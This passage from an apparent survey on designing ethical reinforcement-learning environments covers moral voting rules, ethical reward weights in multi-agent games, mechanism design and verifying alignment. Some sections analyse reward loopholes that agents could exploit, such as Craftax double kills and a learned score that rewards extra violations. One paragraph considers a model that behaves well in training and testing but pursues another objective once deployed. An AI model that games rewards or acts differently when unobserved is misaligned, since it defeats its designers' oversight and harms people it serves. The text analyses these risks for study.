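The bottom row applies their formula to a case where the agent makes only this decision. Diverting wins because it is nearly the best option for both theories. In the experiments, variance voting also chose this compromise when the credences were similar. Nash voting essentially never did, because the theory with more credence spent its whole budget on its favourite option. Nash voting sometimes compromised when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they would face.

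Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that its decision can depend on an option the agent never chooses. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent can divert the trolley towards one person, do nothing, or trigger a "doomsday" that both theories consider by far the worst option. If there are ten people on the main track and the agent faces only this decision, it diverts the trolley when its credence in the utilitarian theory is above 50% without the doomsday option, or above 77% with it. Doomsday spreads out the utilitarian scores more than the deontological ones, so the rescaling shrinks the difference between one death and ten.

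This breaks the independence condition from Arrow's theorem, which applies here because the theories act as voters. Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition, so it can't satisfy independence in every case. Nash voting was unaffected by doomsday, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that it violates Pareto.

Variance voting is useful to a designer of environments because it amounts to a weighted sum. Once the spreads stop changing, each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread, and the designer can give an ordinary learner the combined reward. The resulting policy is optimal for that reward, though it may not be the best policy under either theory. However, the spreads depend on the agent's policy, and in some environments they never stop changing.

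These experiments show how the voting rules behave, but they use hand-chosen scores. Setting the deontological penalty for pushing at 40 instead of 4 would change the results even after rescaling. A designer also needs a source for the credences, and if that source is a survey of stakeholders, the stakeholders still have to agree on how to combine their answers.

### Aligning to one group's stated values

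A designer can avoid combining everybody's values by using only one group's values. For an organisation such as a fire department, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues propose computing every protocol that no other protocol beats on all of the organisation's values, then letting the organisation's decision-makers choose one. The decision-makers don't have to agree on a ranking in advance, but they need the authority to decide for the people affected.

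Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours to sort the people into clusters with similar priorities. Their algorithm learns separate value weights and a separate policy for each cluster. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how important they think it is. That assumption might fail for privacy in the care home if residents think of closed doors and staff think of medical records.

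Separate policies work well where the robot serves one person at a time. It can follow Ada's priorities in her room and Ben's in his. In the corridor, though, it has to choose one speed for everybody and either record video or not. For those decisions the home still needs a single ranking or set of weights, and a majority vote among residents, families and staff could again produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

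## Handling several agents at once

Suppose two cleaning robots from different suppliers share the care home's corridor. Each robot's gain from cleaning depends on whether the other cleans too, so its best policy may depend on what the other does. The standard model for this is a *Markov game*, which extends a Markov decision process by letting the next state and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions.

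If the other agents keep to fixed policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is its *best reply* to them. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent's policy is a best reply to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own. A *dominant* policy is a best reply to anything the others might do, so an agent that has one doesn't need to predict their behaviour.

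### Two ways to pay for cooperation

Each robot can clean its half of the corridor (cooperate) or leave it dirty (defect). Its individual reward is:

| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Defecting earns a robot more whatever the other robot does, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

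With a *separate bonus*, the designer gives each robot an extra reward w for cleaning its own half. Cooperating then gets a robot 3 + w against a cooperator and w against a defector. This beats defecting against a cooperator if w is above 2, and against a defector if w is above 1, so cooperation is dominant once w exceeds 2. If w is between 1 and 2, each robot does best by doing the opposite of the other, so there are equilibria in which only one robot cleans. These equilibria remain when w is exactly 2, because a robot whose partner cleans does equally well whether or not it cleans.

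Now suppose the designer's only sensor shows whether the whole corridor is clean. The designer can then pay only a *joint bonus*, which each robot gets if both cooperate:

| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + w | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if w is above 2, but mutual defection is an equilibrium for every w, because a robot that cleans while the other defects gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting too. A large incentive can therefore make ethical conduct an equilibrium without making it the only one.

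Which equilibrium the agents end up in is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. A robot that expects the other to cooperate with probability p gains by cooperating if p(3 + w) > 5p + (1 − p), or

p > 1/(w − 1)

With a joint bonus of 3, a robot will clean only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to cooperate. With a bonus of 11, a chance of about 10% is enough, and with a bonus of 101, about 1%. But even with a larger bonus, two robots that have only ever seen each other defect have no reason to start cleaning.

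If the designer can install a sensor for each half, combining the two bonuses makes cooperation dominant. Each robot gets 1.1 if its own half is clean and another 1 if both halves are clean. Cooperating then earns a robot 1.1 in total against a defector and 5.1 against a cooperator.

Asking agents for information can create the same problem. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjöström, 2002) describes a planner who asks at least three fully informed agents to report the facts and ignores a single dissenter. No agent can change the result alone, so telling the truth is an equilibrium, but telling the same lie can be one too. Economists therefore normally require every equilibrium outcome to be good.

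How the agents adapt also affects which equilibrium they reach. Maskin and Sjöström cite work on one class of mechanisms in which evolutionary dynamics can lead to the "wrong" equilibrium. In the particular mechanism studied, however, agents that keep switching to their best reply reach the right one.

### Extending the ethical weight to several agents

In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar extended their theorem about the ethical weight to Markov games. Each agent has its own R0, RN and RE. The ethical rewards depend only on the state and the agent's own action, and every agent gets the same ethical reward for the same action. No action can earn both praise and a penalty in the same state.

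The theorem covers finite games in which each agent has a policy that meets two requirements, whatever the other agents do:

1. It does as well as possible on both norms and praise.
2. It earns at least as much individual reward as any other policy that is ethical against those agents.

Some ethical weight then makes all these policies dominant, by much the same argument as for a single agent.

The separate bonus fits the theorem. If cleaning earns praise of 1, cooperating is the only ethical policy, and any weight above 2 makes it dominant. The joint bonus doesn't fit, because neither action earns praise against a defector. Both actions then count as ethical, and defecting earns more individual reward, so cooperating fails the second requirement. Ethical rewards can't depend directly on another agent's action, but a joint bonus can still enter through the state, for example as praise for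 reporting a corridor that both robots have cleaned.

To compute the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first find each agent's ethical policy while the others follow arbitrary policies, such as standing still. Then, for each agent in turn, they fix the other agents' policies at the ethical ones and compute the single-agent weight. They use the largest of these weights.

This procedure also requires that a weight large enough when the others behave ethically is large enough when they don't. The separate bonus meets this condition, because the required weight is 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. But if the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 3.5 instead of 5, the procedure would return a weight just above 0.5. With a weight of 0.6, a robot that cleans alone gets 0.6, whereas it would get 1 by defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The theorem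 still holds, since any weight above 1 makes cooperation dominant, but the procedure doesn't find such a weight.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind situations where only some of the agents need to help, as when several people pass a drowning child. Their definition of an ethical policy doesn't quite capture this. It requires each agent to maximise its own praise, so if praise goes to whoever reaches the child first, the ethical policy is for everyone to dive in.

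### Sharing apples in the Gathering Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Gathering Game, in which two agents collect apples on a grid of 12 squares. Apples grow on three of the squares, and an empty one regrows its apple with a probability of 5% per step if nobody is standing on it. Each agent needs ten apples to survive, but Agent 2 always wins when both step onto the same apple. The agents can also put apples into a donation box or take them out. The rewards are:

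- *Individual:* 1 for each apple gathered, −1 for each apple donated, and −1 for every step with fewer than ten apples
- *Norms:* −1 for taking from the box with ten or more apples
- *Praise:* 0.7 for donating with more than ten apples while the box has room

When the box could hold five apples and the discount factor was 0.8, Agent 1 needed an ethical weight of 2.6 and Agent 2 needed 1.6, so both got 2.6. The weight was 2.2 when the box could hold one apple and 1.9 when it could hold 15.

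The agents learned separately with Q-learning for 60,000 episodes. In 50 test simulations without ethical rewards, Agent 1 failed to survive 60% of the time. With ethical rewards, both agents survived every time, whatever the size of the box. Agent 2 secured its own ten apples and then filled the box. Agent 1 took apples out until it had enough, and then sometimes donated too. Larger boxes left the apples more equally divided.

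For comparison, the agents also learned from separate ethical and individual rewards, using an algorithm that ranks objectives. When ethics ranked first, both agents survived, though Agent 2 had about five fewer apples than with the combined reward. When the individual objective ranked first, only Agent 2 survived. A designer who can't choose the agents' priorities might therefore prefer to combine the rewards.

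The theorem probably doesn't cover this game. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that each agent has a dominant policy, which is to gather as many apples as it can, donate any surplus at once and take nothing from the box when it has enough. But "gather as many apples as you can" doesn't specify which way to walk. Suppose both agents stand on the same square, next to two ripe apples. Agent 1 should go for whichever apple Agent 2 leaves, so neither move is best against everything Agent 2 might do.

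The moral choices depend much less on the other agent. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' example state, taking an unneeded apple from the box is worth −w and donating is worth 0.7w − 1, whatever the other agent does. This is probably why the method still worked.

The computed weights also seem too small to ensure that agents donate at once. Suppose an agent has 11 apples, the box has room and there is a ripe apple on the next square that nobody else will take. The agent can donate and then gather, or do the same two things in reverse:

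- donate first: (0.7w − 1) + 0.8
- gather first: 1 + 0.8(0.7w − 1)

Donating first is better only if w is above 2.86, and all three weights are lower than that. Donating one step late does no harm here, but it isn't the ethical policy the method is supposed to guarantee.

### Larger games and weaker guarantees

Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024), in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, criticise this method for assuming that every agent can observe the whole environment and that each has an optimal behaviour whatever the others do. They call these assumptions "hardly true" in larger and more realistic environments. They also point out that the guarantee requires learning algorithms that provably converge, which are too slow for such environments.

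Their alternative uses neural networks and has three steps:

1. Train the agents with a very large ethical weight (10 in the experiments) to get a reference policy for each of them.
2. Start again with a weight of 0. If the trained agents don't match the reference policies, raise the weight and retrain.
3. Combine the rewards using the first weight at which they match.

The aim is an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy. The learning algorithm may not find even this approximate equilibrium.

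The algorithm chooses the next weight by comparing each agent's returns when everybody is selfish with its returns under the reference policies. In the five-agent version of the Gathering Game, one agent had an individual return of −125.3 and an ethical return of −0.3 when everybody was selfish, and −164.7 and 15.3 under the reference policies. Its individual loss of 39.3 divided by its ethical gain of 15.6 is about 2.5, so the algorithm tried a weight of 2.6, and the agents behaved ethically.

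But this calculation compares all agents behaving ethically with all agents behaving selfishly, whereas an equilibrium depends on what one agent gains by changing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with a separate bonus, both robots are better off when both cooperate, so the formula implies that no incentive is needed. Retraining corrects this mistake because the robots keep defecting, and the algorithm has to raise the weight in small steps. Once the weight passes 1, one robot may cooperate while the other defects. Comparing the defector's 5 with the 3 from mutual cooperation then gives the correct threshold of 2.

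In their successor paper, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, replace the formula with a binary search. They start with the interval from 0 to 10, train at the midpoint and keep the half that should contain the threshold. The reference policies now come from an algorithm that puts ethics first. The table gives the share of simulations in which every agent survived in both papers:

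| Version of the game | Agents | Ethical weight | Survival with ethical rewards | Survival without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller map | 3 | 2.8 | 100% | 0% |
| 2024, larger map | 5 | 2.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 2025, two efficient gatherers | 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 10% |
| 2025, four efficient gatherers | 5 | 1.72 | 98% | 66% |

In the 2024 versions, agents saw only a 9 × 9 area around them, and in 1,000 simulations the trained agents never took an apple they didn't need. The 2025 games had more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for a table. The improvements in survival are large, but all four versions use the same basic game and the same moral value.

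The 2025 test for a sufficient weight adds up the ethical returns of all the agents, so one agent's gain can hide another's loss. In the game with four efficient gatherers and one inefficient one, the total was slightly higher than under the reference policies (29.3 versus 29.1). But the inefficient agent no longer received any praise for donating, and its individual return fell from −7.9 to −18.1. A designer who cares about the weakest agent should check each agent separately.

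Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns for very little ethical gain. In theory, every sufficiently large weight leads to the same best policies, but this result is a practical reason to avoid excessive weights when agents learn with neural networks.

The definition of success is also weaker. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues require only that at least one Nash equilibrium be ethical and serve the individual objectives as well as any ethical equilibrium can. An environment with a joint bonus above 2 could meet this definition while mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Mayoral-Macau claims that anybody who trains agents in such an environment will get aligned ones, but this requires that there be no unethical equilibrium for the agents to reach. In the 2025 experiments, agents that learned independently reached ethical behaviour, but this doesn't show that other learners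 would.

### When only the agents know what is right

So far, the designer has been able to say which acts deserve a reward. But sometimes the right outcome depends on facts that only the agents know. Implementation theory, a part of mechanism design, studies when a designer can still get the right outcome by choosing the rules of a game. A *social choice rule* lists the right outcomes for each possible set of facts. A mechanism *implements* the rule if its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the right ones, whatever the facts are.

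Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one fuel for Alice and Bob. They know whether the present matters most to them (state 1) or the future does (state 2), but the authority doesn't. Their rankings are:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, state 1 | gas | oil | coal | nuclear |
| Bob, state 1 | nuclear | oil | coal | gas |
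| Alice, state 2 | nuclear | gas | coal | oil |
| Bob, state 2 | oil | gas | coal | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Asking them for the state doesn't work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so each always gives the answer that favours their own choice. This game does work:

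| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks top | oil | coal |
| Alice picks bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers left whatever Alice does, so Alice picks top and they get oil. In state 2, Alice prefers bottom whatever Bob does, so Bob picks right and they get gas.

Maskin proved that any rule that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium must satisfy *monotonicity*. An outcome that is right under the rule in one state must also be right in any other state where it hasn't fallen relative to any alternative in any agent's ranking. This is because an equilibrium that produces the outcome in the first state is still an equilibrium in the second. An agent would deviate only to get something it prefers, and it would already have preferred that in the first state, since the outcome hasn't fallen in its ranking.

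Many ethical rules violate monotonicity when the agents are self-interested. Suppose two robots know whether Ada or Ben is in more pain, and there is one dose of painkiller. One robot earns its reward if Ada gets the dose, and the other if Ben does. The robots rank the outcomes the same way whoever is in more pain, so the rule "treat whoever is in more pain" isn't monotonic. No mechanism that relies only on the robots' choices can therefore implement it in Nash equilibrium. The designer could instead measure the pain independently, or make the robots' rewards depend on how much the treated patient recovers, so that their rankings depend on who is in more pain.

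With at least three agents, monotonicity is also sufficient for a rule to be implementable if the rule satisfies *no veto power*, which means that an outcome must count as right whenever all the agents except at most one rank it first. An ethical rule may well break this condition, because neglecting Ben would have to count as right if every robot but one ranked it first. Such a rule might still be implementable, since the condition isn't necessary.

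More refined equilibrium concepts make it possible to implement many rules that aren't monotonic. But Maskin and Sjöström note that a rule can still depend only on how agents rank outcomes, not on how strongly they prefer them, which excludes utilitarianism and various forms of egalitarianism. Payments can reveal some of that strength, because an agent who chooses between a dose and a sum of money is ranking them. If money has the same value to everybody, some mechanisms make honesty a dominant strategy and pick the outcome with the highest total value. But their payments generally don't add up to zero, so somebody has to cover a deficit or take a surplus out of the group.

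The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* is about making honesty a dominant strategy in voting. Suppose a rule picks one winner from the voters' rankings, accepts every strict ranking and has at least three possible winners. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, is about whether rankings can be combined when they are assumed to be honest.

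The Borda count, which Borda intended only for "honest men", can reward voters for misreporting their preferences. Suppose the residents, families and staff of the care home use it to vote on the robot's top value, with 4 points for first place, then 3, 2 and 1. The residents' honest ranking is privacy, safety, independence, comfort. The families and staff both rank safety first and privacy second. Safety then wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points, against 10 for privacy. If the residents falsely rank safety last, it gets only 9 points and privacy wins.

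Requiring only a Nash equilibrium doesn't avoid the problem when the rule always picks a single winner. Maskin and Sjöström report that, if every strict ranking is possible and at least three options can win, the only monotonic rules are again dictatorships.

The theorem doesn't apply if the possible rankings are restricted. For example, if the groups have single-peaked preferences about the corridor speed, the designer can choose the median of their favourite speeds. If these are 2, 4 and 6 km/h, the robot drives at 4. The group that wants 6 gains nothing by asking for 10, because the median is still 4.

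## Checking that a learning agent finds the ethical policy

Even when the ethical policy is the agent's best one, the agent has to find it by trial and error. Some simple learning algorithms have been proven to find it eventually, but designers have to rely on tests for the algorithms that large systems use.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Write Q(s, a) for the estimate that Q-learning stores for action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate towards what the agent has just observed:

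Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The *learning rate* α sets how far the estimate moves. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the estimates converge to the optimal values (with probability 1) under three conditions:

1. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and its rules don't change.
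2. The agent keeps trying every action in every state, without end.
3. The learning rate shrinks fast enough for the estimates to settle, but slowly enough for them to recover from early mistakes. A rate of 1/n on the nth try works.

An agent that then picks the action with the highest estimate follows an optimal policy, which in an ethical environment is also ethical-optimal. The theorem doesn't give the number of steps this takes.

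The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that asking a question earns 1 if the answer is valid, which happens 60% of the time, and 0 otherwise, while staying silent always earns 0.5. With a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of questions asked so far, the estimate for asking is the average reward so far. It approaches 0.6, so the agent learns to ask. With a constant rate of 0.7, every invalid answer cuts the estimate to at most 0.3. The agent then prefers silence, and it still makes this mistake after a million questions.

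Deep reinforcement learning has no such general theorem. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. Mayoral Macau and colleagues know of no deep algorithm that keeps the convergence guarantee. Several agents learning at once also violate the first condition, even when they store their estimates in tables, because each agent's learning changes the environment for the rest. Mayoral Macau and colleagues think separate learners are more likely to converge if each has a dominant policy, but don't claim to have proved this for games in general.

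### Learning runs in the litter game and the survey agent

In the two-agent litter game, Rodríguez Soto and two co-authors also trained agents with ethical rewards, repeating the training 300 times for each set of rewards. After training, the agents behaved as follows:

| Rewards during training | Steps per trip | Somebody got hurt | Litter ended up in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
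| Individual, plus a penalty for hitting | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| Individual, penalty and praise for using the bin | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

Behaving ethically made trips 11% longer. Almost all of the delay came from not hitting anybody, and using the bin every time added only 0.03 steps.

A learning curve can level off because the agent is stuck on a policy that isn't its best, so Rodríguez Soto compared the curves with the highest reward the agents could get. An agent earns 17 when no litter delays it and about 25 when it takes the litter to the bin. Each should happen half the time, so the highest average reward is 21. The ethical agents' curve levelled off at 21. This is good evidence that they found the best policy, because any run that fell short would have lowered the average, and no run could exceed the maximum to make up for it. But the check only works if the game is small enough for someone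 to calculate the highest possible reward.

The survey agent in *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-Game Surveys* (Roselló-Marín, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test. It had 12 questions to ask during a three-level game of Pong with menus between the levels. The researchers ran 500 games to estimate the transition probabilities and calculated that the ethical weight had to exceed 0.49237. They set the weight to 0.5 and trained the agent with Q-learning for 1,000 episodes, each a complete game.

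The ethical agent learned to ask most of its questions in the menus and far fewer during play, while an agent trained only on the individual reward did the opposite. The ethical agent also got valid answers to a higher percentage of its questions, but it took longer to learn. Roselló-Marín and colleagues present these results as curves and don't give the numbers in the text.

The ethical agent got a better response rate even though the other agent was the one trained to collect answers, probably because of how the player was simulated. The player was a program with fixed probabilities. During play, it ignored 10% of questions and skipped 30% of the rest, and the agent could never ask a skipped question again. In the menus after the start, it ignored none and skipped only 5%. It also sometimes answered "not available", more often during play. If the player makes these choices in turn, a question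 during level 1 gets a valid answer about 50% of the time, compared with 81% in a menu at the same stage. But the agents had a discount factor of 0.7, so an answer ten steps away counted for only 0.03 times as much as an immediate one, and the selfish agent gained little by saving its questions for the menus.

So the designers had plausibly built a player that answers better when nobody interrupts the game, but people would have to play the game to confirm this.

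The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, for three reasons:

- *The weight.* The margin above the threshold is only 0.0076. A probability estimated from 500 observations can have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and the error is larger for situations that the games rarely reached. The true threshold could therefore be above 0.5.
- *The learning rate.* Roselló-Marín and colleagues set it to 0.7. If it stayed there throughout training, the convergence theorem doesn't cover the run, because the player's answers are random.
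- *The norms.* In the starting menu, the simulated player is free but never gives a valid answer, so both asking and waiting break a norm. Even the best policy therefore breaks norms.

A weight of 1 would have solved the first problem at no cost.

### Breaches while the agent is learning

The second condition of the convergence theorem conflicts with ethics because it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the forbidden ones.

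Suppose a robot picks a random action 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If one of its four actions is forbidden, it will take that action in about 2.5% of steps even after it has learned not to, or about 500 times over 1,000 episodes of 20 steps. In the litter game, the agents that received a penalty for hitting also broke the norm occasionally during training, which shows up as dips in their reward.

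Larger systems need far more training. Mayoral Macau and colleagues trained their agents for 80,000 episodes of 500 steps, and Singh and colleagues trained each of theirs for a billion steps. Nobody could allow that in a care home, so the designer has to train the robot in a simulator and then turn off its random exploration. The robot will then behave well in the care home only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

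Blocking the forbidden actions during training also prevents these breaches. Singh and colleagues note that safety then depends on the blocking mechanism rather than on the agent. An environment designer may accept this, because removing an action is one of the permitted changes, but the block then has to stay in place. If the agent's table of value estimates starts at 0, any action it has never tried still has an estimate of 0. In a state where every permitted action has a negative value, the agent will therefore rate the forbidden action highest as soon as somebody removes the block.

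### Good averages with bad episodes

A designer testing a reward-maximising agent tends to look at averages, which can hide a few very bad episodes. A comparison by Singh and colleagues in the survival game Craftax shows that the result of such a test depends heavily on what the evaluator counts.

They tested every agent in the same environment, for about 2,400 episodes per setting. This environment counted each kill but neither punished the agent nor stopped the game. Some of the training environments ended an episode at the first kill, so tests there could not have recorded more than one violation per episode. The game's own achievement records would also have missed repeat kills, because they note only the first kill of each type of creature.

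The training methods were indistinguishable when compared only on averages, as Singh and colleagues expected. Any combination of average score and average violations on the best attainable frontier can also come from some linear weighting, so a per-episode rule cannot beat linear weighting on these averages.

The agents differed in how their violations were distributed across episodes. The agent with a budget of one kill per episode never killed three times in a single episode, while the linearly weighted agent killed at least three times in 1.7% of episodes.

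But an agent can stay within its budget and still do harm. The agent with a budget of one kill per episode still killed something in about half of its episodes (one of the paper's tables gives 48% and another 56%). The agent with a limit on its average did so in 48%. If the norm is "never kill a harmless creature", the first agent was no better than the second. A version with a budget of zero had almost no violations, but scored about 3 points lower.

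Allowing the agent more kills didn't improve its score in this game. When the budget rose from one kill to two and then four, the score went from 34.2 to 34.0 and then 33.2, while the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.0 to 1.5 and then 2.1. A designer who loosens a limit in the hope of better performance should check that the agent performs better.

An agent can pass every test and still sometimes fail. If 1,000 independent simulations produce no violations, as in the tests by Mayoral Macau and colleagues, they rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.3% per simulation. A robot that failed on 0.3% of nights would fail about once a year. To show with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one night in a million, the designer would need about three million nights without a failure, under the conditions the robot will meet in use.

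### Agents that satisfy the score and miss its purpose

An agent can also pass every test and still behave wrongly if the tests share a flaw with the reward. The survey agent was supposed to avoid interrupting a player engaged in the game, but the study treats the player as engaged only when the paddle is moving. Someone who has moved the paddle into place and is watching the ball come back would count as free, and RN would penalise the agent for leaving that person alone. An agent that learned to interrupt at such moments would score well, and counting interruptions by the same rule wouldn't reveal the problem.

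The Craftax penalty has a small loophole of this kind, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge. It deducts 10 for a step with a violation, even if the agent kills two creatures in that step. Suppose the ethical weight is 0.4, which reduces the deduction to 4, and each kill earns the agent 2.5, roughly their estimate for an extra kill. Killing one creature then lowers the agent's total reward by 1.5, but killing two in the same step raises it by 1. Such steps were rare, and the tests counted both deaths, so a habit of double kills would have shown up in the results. The loophole is a good reason to test an agent with a different measure from the one used in training.

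Scores that a program learns from examples can fail in a less obvious way. Singh and colleagues trained a small network to score episodes by showing it pairs labelled with which episode was better. For the task about harmless creatures, the examples included episodes with up to 11 violations, and the network learned to score worse conduct lower. For a task about killing distant enemies, no example had more than one violation. At a game score of 40, the network scored an episode with three violations at −21.9 and an episode with one violation at −26.2, so an agent that had already committed one violation could raise the network's score by committing two more. The agents trained on this score lost about 1.5 points in the game and were no safer.

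In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) discuss the more worrying possibility that a model might do what its designers want throughout training and then pursue a different objective once it is in use. They consider this unlikely in small models but theoretically possible in large ones. Tests can't rule it out if the model behaves well whenever it is tested, so a designer might want a proof about the program itself.

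### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs, and that some but not all programs have. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to alignment. They assume the ethical question is already settled by a *judge* that takes any input and output and returns whether the output is acceptable. A program is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. The theorem implies that no verifier can decide, for every program, whether it is aligned.

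A program that contradicts its verifier illustrates the result. The program contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. The verifier is always wrong, because the program does something unacceptable if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned".

The theorem also follows from Turing's 1936 proof that the *halting problem* is unsolvable: no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Given any program P, we can build a care-home robot that, on its nth night, runs P from the beginning for n steps. If P has stopped by then, the robot unlocks the medicine cabinet. Otherwise, it does its job perfectly. The robot is aligned if and only if P never stops, so a verifier that worked on every robot would solve the halting problem.

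Melo and colleagues recommend building systems that always halt, and claim that this makes alignment and other properties decidable. This robot is also a counterexample to that claim. It finishes its work every night, yet deciding whether it will ever misbehave is as hard as the halting problem. Halting is enough only if the number of possible inputs is also finite, as it is in their example of a neural network with fixed-size inputs.

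### Systems that a designer can still verify

Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that must give a correct answer for every program. It doesn't rule out a verifier that sometimes replies "don't know" but is right whenever it does answer. It also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, and a designer can choose to build a program that is easy to prove things about.

Melo and colleagues suggest starting with components that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if the neural network proposes a speed above the corridor limit, the care-home robot's last component could reduce it to the limit. A one-line proof then shows that the robot's commanded speed never exceeds the limit, whatever the network has learned, but the proof covers only speed.

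A more general version runs the judge on every output and replaces anything unacceptable with an output known to be safe. This works for any program that halts, if somebody can write the judge and a safe output always exists. A safe output may not exist when Ada is halfway to her bed and Ben's alarm sounds.

The judge must also look at more than one output at a time. Melo and colleagues warn that a guarantee about a single language model output may not hold when the model runs in a loop as an agent. Suppose the robot moves a chair ten centimetres each night. The judge accepts every move, and after two weeks the chair blocks the fire door. To prevent this, the judge needs to know where the chair is or how far the robot has already moved it.

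In a finite environment, the designer can check a learned policy directly. If the policy is a table with one action per state, the check for norms has three steps:

1. List the states in which the agent might start.
2. For each listed state, look up the policy's action and check whether it breaks a norm. Add every state that could come next.
3. Stop when there are no new states to add.

With 100,000 states and four possible successors for each, this takes at most 400,000 steps, which a computer finishes in moments. If the check finds no breach, the policy never breaks a norm from those starting states, however long it runs. To check praise as well, the designer calculates the policy's V_E and compares it with the highest attainable value. The check applies to the finished policy, so it works whether or not the learning algorithm had a convergence guarantee.

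The result holds for the model of the environment, so it may not hold in the real environment if the transition function contains errors. The check also becomes impractical for large environments, such as the 2025 versions of the Gathering Game. Similarly, a designer could test a neural network on every possible 20-bit input, since there are only about a million, but not on every 300-bit input, since there are about 10⁹⁰. Melo and colleagues point to a method that divides the inputs of some networks into regions where the network behaves linearly, so a verifier can examine a whole region at once.

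### Whether the halting problem makes moral machines impossible

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue for a much stronger conclusion. The target is machines that learn general moral principles from data and then apply them without human control. The argument has three steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation and in time.
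2. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether such a machine will reach a decision or go on calculating for ever.
3. It is therefore impossible to build a moral agent of this kind.

Passamonti gives the example of a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft. Just before the strike, it detects civilians whom the enemy seems to be using as human shields. The drone must work out whether to abort, and if it is still calculating when it reaches the target, it will bomb the base without having decided to.

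The third step doesn't follow from the second. Turing showed that no single checker can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. The argument depends on the claim that nobody can establish whether this particular drone will reach a decision, and for many programs that is easy to establish. A program that only compares two numbers, for example, will always stop.

The drone might decide every time even if nobody could predict or prove that it would. Passamonti concedes that the halting problem doesn't make all of the drone's decisions incomputable, and says only that their outcome stays uncertain until the drone makes them.

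Passamonti could reply that moral agency requires the guarantee itself, and part of the essay suggests this view. The argument would then be valid for any machine without such a guarantee, but it would probably exclude people too. Passamonti says a human operator would always reach a decision, but gives no evidence. People sometimes freeze in emergencies, and nobody can prove in advance that a particular officer won't.

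The essay also claims that its conclusion holds for any machine-learning model, including neural networks. But as Melo and colleagues point out, an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it carries out a fixed number of operations for each input. Passamonti stresses that nobody can read what such a network has learned. That makes the network's decisions hard to predict, but it doesn't affect whether the calculation ends.

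A drone that runs a network repeatedly while searching for a plan might never stop. The designer can prevent this with a time limit, for example by making the drone abort if it hasn't decided within two seconds. Melo and colleagues propose a similar limit on the number of steps. Passamonti might object that a drone that aborts when time runs out hasn't weighed the civilians' lives. That may be true, but it is an objection to a crude fallback rule and has nothing to do with the halting problem.

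### When the best decision takes too long to find

A timer guarantees that an agent reaches a decision, but not that the decision is good. How good it can be in the time available depends on the problem's *computational complexity*, which measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Passamonti cites Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) as showing that moral problems are mathematically intractable because there are so many combinations of choices. Passamonti also says that the halting problem leads to the same conclusion without the complex mathematics.

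An undecidable problem has no procedure that gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. An intractable problem may have such a procedure, but it takes far too long on large cases. Intractability results like Stenseke's are more relevant to a care-home robot, because its choices are finite but can be very numerous.

Suppose 20 residents need help during the night. Each visit has its own length and deadline, some delays are worse than others, and the robot must walk between the rooms. The robot could visit the residents in 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A computer checking a billion orders per second would need 77 years to find the best one. With ten residents, it would need less than a hundredth of a second.

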